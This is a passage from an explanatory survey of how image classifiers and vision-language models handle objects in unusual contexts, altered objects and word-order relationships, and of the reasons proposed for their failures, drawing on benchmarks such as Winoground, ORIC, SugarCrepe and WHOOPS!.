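People scored 23 points lower when objects appeared in the wrong surroundings than when they appeared with almost none. DenseNet, a convolutional network, lost about half as much and ended up well ahead of people. It received only a crop of the object with a few pixels around it, so it saw little of the scene that could mislead it.

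People had only a fifth of a second and could type any word, while the networks chose from 55 labels and had no time limit, so the experiment doesn't show that a DenseNet from 2021 was better than people at recognising out-of-place objects. Given a few seconds, most people would surely spot a toaster in a bathtub. The experiment does show that people rely heavily on context at first glance, so a classifier's use of context is not a sign of a defect. The problem arises when context misleads a classifier that has no way to correct its first guess.

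CRTNet, which Bomatter and colleagues designed, has a mechanism for this. It makes one prediction from the object alone, $y_t$, and another from the object and its surroundings together, $y_{t,c}$. It also estimates how reliable the first prediction is, as a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and combines them:

$$y = p\,y_t + (1-p)\,y_{t,c}$$

Suppose a mug is floating in a doorway. The probability of "mug" is 0.8 based on the object alone, but the doorway reduces this to 0.3. The final probability is an average of the two, with weight $p$ on the first and $1 - p$ on the second. If the mug is large and sharp, $p$ might be 0.9, and the final probability is 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. If it is small and blurred, $p$ might be 0.2, and the result is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.

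Across the simulated conditions, CRTNet's scores rose and fell much as people's did, with a correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.66 for DenseNet. A version of CRTNet that predicted from the object alone also reached 0.89, so the correlation is not good evidence that CRTNet and people use context in the same way. Much of the similarity may reflect that small objects are hard for both people and models. The table also shows that weighing the two predictions has limited benefit, because CRTNet still scored about 25 points lower in unfitting scenes than with almost no surroundings.

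### Unexpected objects and missing ones

Vision-language models can overlook an object that doesn't belong in a scene, or report one that usually does but isn't there. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each from GPT-5 (the August 2025 version). In a picture of an office, the model found the computer mouse but reported no train, though one was plainly visible. In a picture of a baseball field, it reported a ball that wasn't there.

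Researchers took 50 yes-or-no questions from an older test, half of them about objects that were present, and kept the pictures but asked about different objects. They changed "Is there a baseball bat?" to "Is there a vehicle?" for a picture with a vehicle visible beside the field. For a country scene with a cow, they replaced a question about a truck with one about a sheep. GPT-5's score fell from 100 to about 61, and three open models fell to about 58. Guessing would score about 50.

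Li and colleagues argue that the pictures did not cause the difference, since they stayed the same. But the questions asked about different objects, and a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may well be smaller and blurrier than the bat. Their full test of 2,000 questions allows a better comparison because they report results by object size. GPT-5 found 94.3% of large objects in the older test and 84.3% in the new one, compared with 88.5% and 71.7% of medium-sized objects and 78.2% and 67.9% of small ones. Unexpected objects were therefore still harder to find at similar sizes, but the gap was about 10 to 17 points rather than 40.

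The full test uses objects chosen automatically from 1,000 photographs. GPT-5 received only a list of the larger objects in each photograph and judged whether each smaller object was likely to be there too. The unlikely objects were used for questions whose correct answer is yes. For questions whose correct answer is no, CLIP picked absent objects that fitted a similar picture well. A check of 300 questions found errors in 2%.

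| Model | Found unexpected objects | Rightly denied absent ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.9% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.6% | 84.7% |
| InternVL3-9B | 71.6% | 82.4% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-13B | 81.5% | 67.6% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (object detector) | 91.7% | 55.1% |

The paper's own table prints 88.6% for GPT-5 in the last column, but its other figures for the model are consistent only with 86.6%.

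The two columns need to be read together, because a model can do well in one just by favouring yes or no. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered no to everything, so it scores 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The detector finds nearly all the unexpected objects but also reports almost half of the absent ones. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL mostly err by missing objects that are present. GPT-5 may be at a slight disadvantage in the first column, since the test consists of objects that it had itself judged unlikely.

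Asking Qwen3-VL to reason step by step made little difference to its overall score, which went from 79.6 to 78.5. Training it on 600 similar questions, with rewards for writing out its reasoning and giving correct answers in the required format, raised the score to 82.8. Nearly all of the gain came from questions about absent objects, which it now answered correctly 89.8% of the time. It still found only 75.9% of the unexpected objects, barely more than before. The training seems to have made the model less likely to report an object just because the scene suggests it, but hardly any better at noticing one that doesn't belong, such as a train in an office.

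### A chicken with three legs

An object can also differ from what a model has learned about objects of its kind. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used image generators to add a leg to 91 familiar animals, and people discarded the pictures in which the extra leg wasn't clearly visible. The researchers also altered car and shoe logos, flags, chessboards and other well-known patterns. They asked the models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

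Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered every question about the unaltered images correctly, but their accuracy on the altered ones averaged 17.05%. They answered correctly for 1.0% of the images of three-legged birds and 2.5% of those of five-legged mammals.

The models gave the familiar number, such as two legs for a bird, in 75.7% of all answers. Vo and colleagues conclude that the models answer from memory. Language models are generally poor at counting, but poor counting alone would produce a range of wrong answers. The figures for the animals alone would be weaker evidence, because a model that looks carefully but overlooks the extra leg also gives the familiar number.

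Other experiments in the paper support the researchers' explanation. Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" on a shoe with four stripes, reduced accuracy by a further two to six points, although it hid nothing. Erasing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, almost doubling it. The stripes and legs were the same as before, so their visibility can't be the only problem.

A strong expectation can also come from the surrounding image, not just from memory. The researchers drew grids of dice or tally marks that followed a simple pattern, with one cell that broke it. The models couldn't have memorised these grids, but they often gave the number that fit the pattern for the odd cell. The neighbouring cells alone misled them, much as a living-room setting can lead a model to label an elephant as a chair.

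On some of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models' reasoning got longer, then declined. The longer reasoning may not have caused the decline, because models may write more about pictures they find difficult. To find out, researchers would have to vary how much a model reasons about the same picture.

A model could in principle use image tools such as cropping and zooming to inspect the legs one by one. According to Vo and colleagues, the models used their tools too little because they were already confident in the familiar answer. The later result with Claude Opus 4.6 on optical illusions doesn't show whether newer models do better at this, since the experimenters had processed those pictures for the model.

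## Relationships between the things in a picture

A picture of a nurse pushing a doctor in a wheelchair contains the same things as a picture of a doctor pushing a nurse. A classifier that returns "nurse", "doctor" and "wheelchair" is right about both and misses the only difference between them. (The program that captioned an equestrian statue as a man riding a horse did the reverse, getting the relationship right and missing the bronze.)

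Researchers therefore test relationships on CLIP-type models and vision-language models, which work with whole sentences.

### Two pictures and two captions with the same words

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, had four experts write 400 pairs of captions and find a photograph for each caption. The two captions in a pair use the same words in a different order. One pair is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model rates how well each caption fits each picture, which gives four scores per pair. These scores are invented:

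| Picture | "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" |
|---|---|---|
| Bulb among plants | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Plants inside a bulb | 0.35 | 0.36 |

For the text score, the model has to rate the right caption higher than the wrong one for each picture. It passes by 0.01 in both rows. For the image score, it has to rate the right picture higher than the wrong one for each caption. It fails in the first column, where the wrong picture gets 0.35 and the right one 0.31. The group score requires all four comparisons to be right, so the model fails that too.

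Random scores would pass the text test 25% of the time, and the image test equally often, because each test requires two comparisons to be correct. The group test requires both correct combinations to score higher than both wrong ones. There are six ways to pick the top two of four scores, and only one is right, so the chance level is 16.7%.

| Viewer | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
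| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Random scores | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| VinVL | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| FLAVA | 32.3% | 20.5% | 14.3% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| VisualBERT | 15.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |

Thrush and colleagues tested 12 families of models, and none reached chance on the group score. On the lightbulb pair, only the larger ViLLA model got everything right, by a margin of 0.00013.

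A model that gives one picture the higher score whatever the caption, as the invented model does, fails the image and group tests every time, which is worse than chance. This seems to have happened often with pairs of photographs from the same series, on which most models had a group score of zero. A model that ignored word order completely would also score zero on every test, because it would give both captions the same score and a tie counts as a failure.

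The human scores are probably too low. At least ten online workers judged each combination of picture and caption without seeing the alternatives. In one item, all ten accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both pictures, and this tie counted against them. The task would have been easier if they had seen the two pictures side by side.

Some items also test things other than relationships. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the items needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording. A model can solve other items without understanding how two objects are related. For example, it can tell a fire truck from a truck fire because they are different things. On 26 items where the swap was of this sort or otherwise changed both objects and relations, CLIP's text score was 80.8%, slightly above the human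 score of 76.9%.

### The grass that ate the horse

Four hundred mixed items are too few to show which relationships models get wrong. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced a test with more than 50,000 items, built from photographs whose objects, properties and relationships people had already recorded. For each picture, the model chooses between a correct caption, such as "the horse is eating the grass", and the same caption with the objects swapped. BLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, gave the swapped caption, "the grass is eating the horse", a probability of 81%.

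CLIP chose the right caption for 63% of the relationships, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 62% on a similar test with swapped properties, such as a black jacket and a blue sky. BLIP scored 88% on properties but averaged only 56% on verbs. Flava scored 25% on relationships. A model that treats a caption as an unordered bag of words would score about 50%. That description fits CLIP better than Flava, which must have been sensitive to word order and rated the wrong order higher to score so far below 50%.

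Yuksekgonul and colleagues also showed why earlier tests had missed the problem. In those tests, models had to find a picture's caption among thousands written for other pictures. When the researchers shuffled the words of every caption, most models did almost as well. If only one picture in the collection shows a horse on grass, the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to match it to its caption. CLIP is trained on similar comparisons, so it can do well in training while learning little about word order.

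The researchers then trained CLIP further on batches that included captions with swapped words, as well as pictures that closely resembled each other. Its score rose from 63% to 81% on relationships and from 62% to 71% on properties. In a third test, where the model had to pick the original caption from five versions with different word orders, its score rose from 46% to 86% on one set of photographs and from 59% to 91% on another.

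These gains were less impressive than they looked. A program can reject the caption about grass eating a horse without seeing the picture, because grass doesn't eat horses. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tried two text-only programs on ten tasks from this test and two similar ones. One program rates how plausible a sentence is, and the other checks its grammar. On nine of the ten tasks, text-only programs beat the best of 17 CLIP models. Winoground doesn't have this weakness, because each of its captions is correct for one of the two pictures.

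CLIP's original scores still count against it despite the flaw. CLIP could have used the same clue to score far above 63%, but evidently didn't. The flaw does cast doubt on any high score, including the scores after further training.

Hsieh and colleagues made a new test of 7,512 items. ChatGPT wrote plausible but wrong captions, and people removed those that happened to be true. The researchers then discarded items until the text-only programs did no better than guessing. For a caption about a woman behind a fence looking at an elephant, an older method produced a wrong version with a fence standing behind a woman. The new test's version has an elephant behind the fence looking at the woman, which could happen.

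| Change to the caption | People | CLIP (ViT-B/32) | Best of 17 CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object replaced | 100% | 90.9% | 96.9% |
| One relationship replaced | 97% | 69.2% | 74.8% |
| Two objects swapped | 99% | 61.4% | 67.5% |
| Two properties swapped | 100% | 64.0% | 74.9% |

The models were nearly as good as people at detecting a wrong object, but much worse at detecting that the right objects had swapped places. They still did better than chance on swaps, so they didn't ignore word order entirely.

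The new test also gives a fairer estimate of how much training on swapped captions helps. On the old kind of swap, accuracy was 68.8% after further training without wrong captions and 94.4% after training on the same photographs with them. On the new kind, the figures were 70.8% and 75.3%, so most of the apparent progress was probably in spotting odd sentences.

Two later papers suggest that the models may still contain the missing information. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributes the problem to how pictures and text are compared, not to either embedding alone. *Readout Blindness* (2026) argues that models' scores don't reflect spatial directions that their picture encoders retain. This would fit with what Cohen and colleagues found for toys and statues.

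### The dispute over the group score

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score hides much of what models know. They propose to ask only whether the correct pairing has the higher total. With $s_{ij}$ for the score of picture $i$ with caption $j$, and the correct combinations numbered alike, the condition is

$$s_{11} + s_{22} > s_{12} + s_{21}$$

The invented model above passes because the correct pairing totals 0.31 + 0.36 = 0.67, while the wrong one totals 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65. Its tendency to score the second picture higher adds the same amount to both totals and cancels out. But there are only two possible pairings, so random guessing would pass 50% of the time instead of 16.7%.

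| Viewer | Group score | Matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 16.7% | 50% |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.3% | 60.0% |
| SigLIP-L16, a newer CLIP-type model | 13.0% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLM, a very small vision-language model | 7.3% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version) | 69.8% | 91.4% |
| People | 85.5% | at least 89.5% |

The higher chance level explains most of the jump for the small models. CLIP would get its 60% if it recognised the difference in 20% of the pairs and guessed on the rest. The same calculation gives 39% for SigLIP-L16 and 83% for GPT-4.1. CLIP and SigLIP are therefore better at distinguishing word order than their group scores suggest, but CLIP in particular is still poor at it.

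GPT-4.1's 91.4% is a matching score, while the human 85.5% is a group score, so Zhu and colleagues don't make a fair comparison when they describe GPT-4.1's result as the first above human performance. Anyone who picks the right caption for both pictures also satisfies the matching condition. People did this for 89.5% of the pairs, so their matching score is at least that high and may well be higher. GPT-4.1's lead is therefore at most about two points, which is within the margin of error for 400 items.

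The researchers point out that a model can turn its matching score into an equally high group score. It takes the pairing with the higher total and trains on that pairing until all four comparisons agree with it. This is legitimate in the sense that the model isn't given the right answers, but it relies on the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one of two pictures, which is very useful information. That information is missing when someone uploads a single photograph and asks whether the plants are around the bulb.

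Their full method repeats this kind of training:

1. The model chooses a pairing for every group of pictures and captions in the test.
2. It keeps only the pairings with a large lead over the alternative.
3. It trains on those pairings as though they were correct.
4. It starts again with a lower threshold, so that more pairings qualify.

This raised the matching score of SigLIP-B16, a smaller version of SigLIP, from 67.0% to 72.5%. The method also produced relative gains of up to 85.7% on tests with one picture and several captions. The old and new measures are identical on those tests, so the gains can't come from a more lenient measure. They still depend on training on the test pictures, so they are better evidence of what a model can learn than of how it behaves when first used.

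In another experiment, the researchers mixed all of Winoground's pictures and captions together, and SigLIP-B16 matched 44.4% of them correctly. That is far above chance among 800 captions, but it's weak evidence that the model recognises relationships, because a model that recognised only the objects could narrow each picture down to its two captions and get about half right by picking at random.

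### Explaining what is odd about a picture

A viewer may also have to notice that a relationship makes no sense. Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues tested this in *Breaking Common Sense* (2023) with WHOOPS!, a collection of 500 strange pictures that thirty designers made with image generators. The designers started with a description of two things that go together, such as Albert Einstein holding a notebook, then replaced one of them, so that Einstein held a smartphone. They needed about 25 attempts for each picture and checked that other people could see what was strange about it.

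The main task is to explain the oddity in one sentence. For a candle burning in a sealed bottle, a good answer would mention that the flame needs oxygen. Workers judged 95% of the human explanations acceptable. BLIP-2, a vision-language model, scored 0% without special training and 27% after training on similar examples. The best model result, 33%, came from giving BLIP-2's caption of the picture to GPT-3, a language model that had no access to the picture itself.

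When GPT-3 received a caption written by a person instead, it scored 68%, so bad descriptions accounted for a little more than half of the gap to human performance. The rest may also come partly from the captions, rather than only from poor reasoning. If a caption mentions a man with a smartphone but doesn't name Einstein, there is nothing to explain. In a later round with GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-3, GPT-4 and two versions of the open model Llama 2 all scored between 69% and 71% with human captions. Such different models would be unlikely to score so similarly if reasoning were the main limit. The judge also made mistakes, agreeing with human ratings only 81–88% of the time.

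Bitton-Guetta and colleagues had BLIP-2 caption 300 pictures of three kinds: strange generated pictures, ordinary generated versions of them, and similar real photographs. The captions were correct for about 89% of both the ordinary generated pictures and the real photographs, but for only 49% of the strange ones, so the errors don't seem to come from the pictures being generated. For example, BLIP-2 described ice skates on a wooden floor as being on an ice rink, replacing the setting in the picture with the expected one.

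### What has improved since 2022

Vision-language models have improved a great deal on Winoground, even by the original group score. The best model in 2022 scored 14.5% on this measure. GPT-4V later reached 58.75% with carefully designed prompts, and GPT-4.1 reached 69.75% in 2025 without the new matching method. There seems to be no published Winoground score for a leading model of 2026.

CLIP-type models have hardly improved on Winoground, where even SigLIP-L16 has a group score of only 13%. *Long Story Short* (2025), which tests such models on Winoground and long captions, calls the problem "still far from solved". Attaching a language model isn't enough either, since SmolVLM scores only 7.3%. Size and training must matter as well. *BEiTScore* (2026) reports that its relatively small model, which was built to judge captions and can process picture and text together, beats the best models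 from the original Winoground study.

Part of GPT-4.1's improvement could come from training on the test. Winoground has been public since 2022, with the correct pairings, and a model that had memorised them could match pictures and captions without understanding either. As with GPT-4o and ImageNet, outsiders can't tell how much this contributed. The 55-point rise since 2022 is good evidence that models perform better on Winoground, but somewhat weaker evidence that they better understand relationships in new pictures.

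Newly made pictures reduce this risk. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) tests ten vision-language models on photographs and artificial scenes in which two objects swap places while the question stays the same. The correct answer changes from "left" to "right", so a model that repeats a remembered answer will get one of the two versions wrong.

Models still have difficulty with odd scenes, but how much depends on the kind of oddity. In 2023, the two best methods on WHOOPS! did well on unsuitable surroundings, such as a snowman on a sunny beach, but poorly on things from the wrong period, such as Renaissance women taking a selfie. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports similarly uneven results on a new set of pictures. GPT-4.1, Gemini and several open models did well when an object was in the wrong setting, but worse when its size or properties were wrong. Most models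 performed close to chance when the oddity lay in an object's function or state, which presumably includes a candle burning in a sealed bottle.

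## Why these failures occur

An image classifier may mistake a bronze statue for a man because it has learned that streets contain far more people than statues. It may also make this mistake because it relies on the statue's outline and not its metal surface. Or the image embedding may represent the metal clearly, but the part of the program that produces the answer may not use that information. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they predict different errors and suggest different fixes.

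### Appearance and expectation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how a viewer should combine what a figure looks like with what usually stands in a street:

$$\frac{P(\text{statue} \mid \text{clues})}{P(\text{person} \mid \text{clues})} = \frac{P(\text{statue})}{P(\text{person})} \times \frac{P(\text{stone} \mid \text{statue})}{P(\text{stone} \mid \text{person})} \times \frac{P(\text{pedestal} \mid \text{statue})}{P(\text{pedestal} \mid \text{person})}$$

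Suppose, using invented numbers, that street photographs show one statue for every 99 people, that a stone-like surface is 50 times more likely on a statue than on a person, and that a pedestal is 10 times more likely under a statue. With the surface alone, the odds of a statue are 50 to 99, a probability of 0.34. Adding the pedestal raises the odds to 500 to 99, a probability of 0.83.

If no pedestal is visible, "person" is therefore still the best single answer for a stone-like figure. A classifier that always gave that answer would be right about two-thirds of the time but would mislabel every statue.

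A softmax classifier can do this calculation exactly. The difference between two of its scores is the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by a factor means adding the logarithm of that factor to the difference. Here, the rarity of statues contributes −4.6, the stone +3.9 and the pedestal +2.3, for a total of +1.6 in favour of "statue".

The formula assumes that people who look like stone are no more likely than other people to be on a pedestal. Street performers break that assumption, because someone who has painted himself grey is probably standing on a box too. If a statue were only twice as likely as a stone-like person to be on a pedestal, the probability of a statue would be about 0.50 instead of 0.83.

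If programs combined clues in this way, context would matter most for small, blurred or briefly seen objects. If a close-up showed a surface 10,000 times more likely on a statue than on a person, the probability of a statue would be 0.990 without the pedestal and 0.999 with it, so the pedestal would add about one percentage point instead of 50. People roughly fit this pattern. In a study by Bomatter and colleagues, they found misplaced objects particularly hard to name when the objects were small.

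In an example from *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* (Yuille and Liu, 2019), researchers pasted a guitar into a picture of a monkey in the jungle, and a neural network labelled the monkey a human and the guitar a bird. Yuille and Liu presume this happened because monkeys rarely carry guitars, and birds are more common than guitars in a jungle.

Expectation clearly affects these models, but Bayes' rule doesn't explain why they give it too much weight. The extra leg on the three-legged birds was clearly visible, yet the models almost never counted it. A model that weighed the evidence sensibly would make that mistake only if it had an implausibly strong prior belief that birds have two legs. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found something similar with optical illusions. Many models gave the same answer as before when an edit to the picture reversed the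 correct answer.

### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned these positions, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes.

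At least three rules fit the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, which was lower for moons because they were smaller. Nothing in the pictures showed which rule the researchers wanted. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it works on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. A test set from the same source as the training pictures can't expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too.

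The usual training penalty makes shortcuts more likely to persist. It pushes up the score of the right label in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network already gives that label. If the grass in a picture is enough to give "cow" a probability of 0.99, the push is 0.01, compared with 0.5 at a probability of 0.5. Learning what a cow looks like would then reduce the penalty very little. The push remains strong only for pictures where the shortcut fails, such as a cow on a beach, so a shortcut should survive as long as such pictures are rare.

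The best evidence for this theory comes from experiments that each removed one shortcut from the training pictures. Training on repainted pictures made ResNet-50 rely more on shape than on texture, and training on random backgrounds made networks much less dependent on context. The theory also explains why ten times as many labelled photographs hardly improved ResNet-50's recognition of drawings and toys, since more pictures of the same kind contain the same shortcuts.

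Yuille and Liu doubt that any collection could be big enough to break every such link, because the number of possible scenes grows explosively. There are about 166 million ways to choose three kinds of object from 1,000, so showing each combination just once would take about 130 times as many pictures as ImageNet has for training. Varying the positions, the lighting or which objects hide others would take even more. Yuille and Liu recommend models that build scenes from reusable parts, but one such model, CompositionalNet, came last in the 2024 comparison on partly hidden objects.

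Researchers can blame a shortcut for almost any failure on unfamiliar pictures after the fact, so a proper test has to name the feature first and then change it. Even that may not be enough, because photographs offer several shortcuts at once. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) introduces two tests of whether removing a network's reliance on one shortcut makes it rely more on others. One test uses watermarks, which the paper reports affect nearly every modern vision model.

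Robbins, in *AI's vision problem*, suggests changing what networks learn instead of removing shortcuts one at a time. A network trained only to predict labels never has to learn that a cat is more like a dog than like an elephant. Researchers can show people three pictures, ask which two are most alike, and train the network on the answers as well. This might make the remaining mistakes less bizarre, but it would help with statues only if the people in the study judged similarity by material as well as by subject.

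### Rewards for ignoring the material

When photographs, sketches and toys of horses all get the label "horse", training doesn't reward a network for keeping track of the medium. Suppose each picture has a kind $k$ (horse) and a medium $m$ (bronze), and the label depends only on $k$. A network that identifies $k$ and discards $m$ then has the same training loss as one that keeps both. Discarding $m$ may even help, because the network doesn't have to learn separately what a horse looks like in each medium.

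CLIP names renditions well, yet Cohen and colleagues found a look-alike direction in its image embeddings that separates real things from toys and statues. This is a counterexample to the idea that training erases the medium. If it did, networks that are good at naming depictions should be bad at telling them from real things, and no later calculation could recover the difference. However, CLIP isn't a pure case of this kind of training, because some captions mention the medium.

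A network trained only on ImageNet's labels is a better test. In *Hidden in plain sight: VLMs overlook their visual representations*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) gave a vision transformer of this kind a reference artwork and two others, then used texture measurements from its last layer to pick which of the two matched the reference's style. The picks were right 74.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the network evidently still held a good deal of information about style after training on subject labels. However, ImageNet contains few paintings, so the network had little chance to learn that style doesn't matter. A stricter experiment would train it on photographs, drawings and toys that share the same labels, then measure again.

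CLIP's embeddings also contain traces of how a picture was made. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) reduced the embeddings of paintings to the few directions along which they vary most. Along these directions, human and AI-generated paintings largely separated, although nobody had trained CLIP to tell them apart. The paper reports the same separation with other image generators and other collections of human paintings, which makes it less likely that the cause was a difference in subject or file processing between the first two collections.

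The invariance argument therefore explains why nothing protects information about the medium, but the evidence doesn't show that training destroys it.

### What captions leave out

CLIP-type models learn from captions, and a caption may describe a bronze rider simply as "a man on a horse". For a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between the embeddings of picture $i$ and text $j$, multiplied by a constant that controls how much small differences count. Training minimises the contrastive loss:

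$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}}} + \ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

Each fraction is a softmax. The left one is the probability of choosing the correct text for picture $i$ from all the texts in the batch, and the right one is the probability of choosing the correct picture for text $i$. The model therefore only has to learn what distinguishes a pair from the others in its batch.

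Suppose a training batch contains the captions "the horse is eating the grass", "a plate of pasta" and "a boat at sea". For the picture of the horse, a model that ignores word order gives them scores of 3, 0 and 0. The right caption gets a probability of 0.91, and the penalty is 0.09. If somebody adds "the grass is eating the horse", that caption also scores 3. The right caption's probability drops to 0.48 and the penalty rises to 0.74, so learning word order would now reduce the penalty substantially. Ordinary batches rarely contain such a pair.

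Similarly, noticing that a statue is bronze doesn't help a model match it to the caption "a man on a horse". Noticing the bronze helps only if the batch also contains a live rider and one of the two captions mentions a statue. Some captions do, so CLIP should learn something about the difference, but less than the pictures show. This fits Cohen and colleagues' results, in which the direction worked better than ordinary sentences.

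Adding captions with swapped words to the training batches helped only slightly when Hsieh and colleagues tested models on plausible wrong captions. The added captions were often absurd, so models could learn to reject them without checking the image. The batches may also not be the only cause of the failures. Having to compress a whole scene into one embedding could contribute too.

### One look or several

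An image classifier runs each picture through its layers once, however difficult the picture is. The human brain seems to process difficult pictures repeatedly. If this difference explains why people do better on difficult pictures, interrupting this repeated processing should make people perform more like classifiers, and extra rounds of processing should help classifiers most with those pictures.

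Tang and colleagues' experiments with fragments support both predictions. But the Hopfield network, which gave AlexNet its extra rounds of processing, didn't help when other objects covered the target. Swin, which processes a picture in one pass, nearly matched people on heavily hidden objects. Repetition may therefore help in some cases, but a network can perform well without it.

Vision-language models usually process an image only once, although they run their language component again for each piece of text they generate. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) attributes differences between these models and people to weak step-by-step visual processing. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) suggests that models may reach conclusions after only a brief assessment of the image and rely on their knowledge of language for the rest.

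Longer reasoning helped models answer O-Bench's questions about hidden objects, but not ORIC's questions about unexpected ones. This may be because reasoning longer over the same image embedding doesn't give the model another look at the picture. An experimenter could compare the effects of reasoning longer and looking again by letting one copy of a model write more text and giving another copy enlarged crops of the picture, with equal computing time for both.

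### Missing or unused information

Researchers often test whether an embedding contains the information a model needs by using a probe, a simple calculation that tries to read the answer directly from the embedding. If the probe succeeds where the full model fails, the information was present but the model didn't use it.

Fu and colleagues did this with vision-language models that combined Vicuna, an open language model, with one of four picture networks. They kept each picture network unchanged, so the direct reading and the full model used the same visual information. The table shows the results with CLIP as the picture network.

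| Task | Guessing | Direct reading | Full model | Full model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is nearer | 50% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Find the same spot in another photograph | 25% | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Find the same part on another object | 25% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Find a part with the same use | 25% | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Match the art style | 50% | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
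| Find the odd object out | 25–33% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

On every task except art style, the full model did hardly any better with the picture than with a blank image. Its answers largely reflected the language model's biases, such as choosing one option letter more often than another. Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose image encoders had been trained together with the rest of the model, generally showed a similar drop.

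The researchers then looked for where the information was lost. They could still read it directly from later stages of the model on most tasks, so it hadn't disappeared on the way. Tuning the prompt on 1,000 examples helped only a little. They also retrained one part of the model at a time on 5,000 examples, adjusting the same number of weights in each. On most tasks, retraining the language part helped more than retraining the picture network or the connection between them.

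The comparison somewhat favours the direct reading. For the matching tasks, the direct reading was given the spots to compare, while the full model had to find the dots and their letters in the picture. For judging distance, the direct reading also had an extra component trained on another dataset. The information wasn't always there. When matching parts with the same use, SigLIP's direct reading scored 24.8%, no better than guessing. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain such large gaps across several tasks.

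Other experiments suggest that models have information they don't use. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the models' internal attention to find the regions with the relevant evidence, then masked parts of the picture to make those regions stand out. Accuracy improved in four families of models without retraining. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the masking changed the models' answers.

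The language part isn't always at fault. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the visual features of three CLIP-based models by limiting how much the image patches could draw on one another. The language part largely made up for the loss. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared probes at several stages with the final answers. Probes at the earlier stages were right more often than the final answers for naming and counting objects, but less often for spatial questions.

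*VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests that models do best when they can attach a clear name to what they have to find, which may explain such differences. If so, a statue should be fairly easy to identify and the posture of a half-hidden cat much harder.

Probes can mislead too. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) repeats a warning from Liao and colleagues that a successful probe can exaggerate how much a model depends on the picture, unless researchers also run the probe with the picture removed. A probe can also rely on a shortcut, as the look-alike direction would if it partly detected blank studio backgrounds. Geirhos and colleagues argue that researchers should never attribute a result to high-level abilities when shortcut learning can adequately explain it.

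### Translating pictures into words

A vision-language model may fail to use visual information because its language model can't interpret it. In many of these models, an adapter converts picture embeddings into a form the language model can process. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) argues that no adapter can do this perfectly, because pictures and words organise the world differently.

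The paper starts with linear adapters, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Such an adapter preserves sums. If the picture embedding for "zebra" equals the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes", a linear adapter can convert all three correctly only if their word embeddings add up the same way. The paper proves that an exact linear adapter exists only if every relation of this kind among the picture embeddings also holds among the word embeddings.

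Many pictures with similar meanings have dissimilar representations in vision models. In a collection of captioned photographs, Gideoni and colleagues found two pictures of a small bird on a branch whose captions had a similarity of 0.97, while the pictures had a similarity of −0.06. They also tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Text models had the right answer among their top ten more than 75% of the time, compared with less than 45% for vision models.

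This doesn't strictly prove that a linear adapter is impossible, because the theorem is about exact sums and relations in real embeddings are only approximate. Many of the analogies also involve countries and cities, which are hard to recognise in a photograph, so they are weak evidence about horses and statues.

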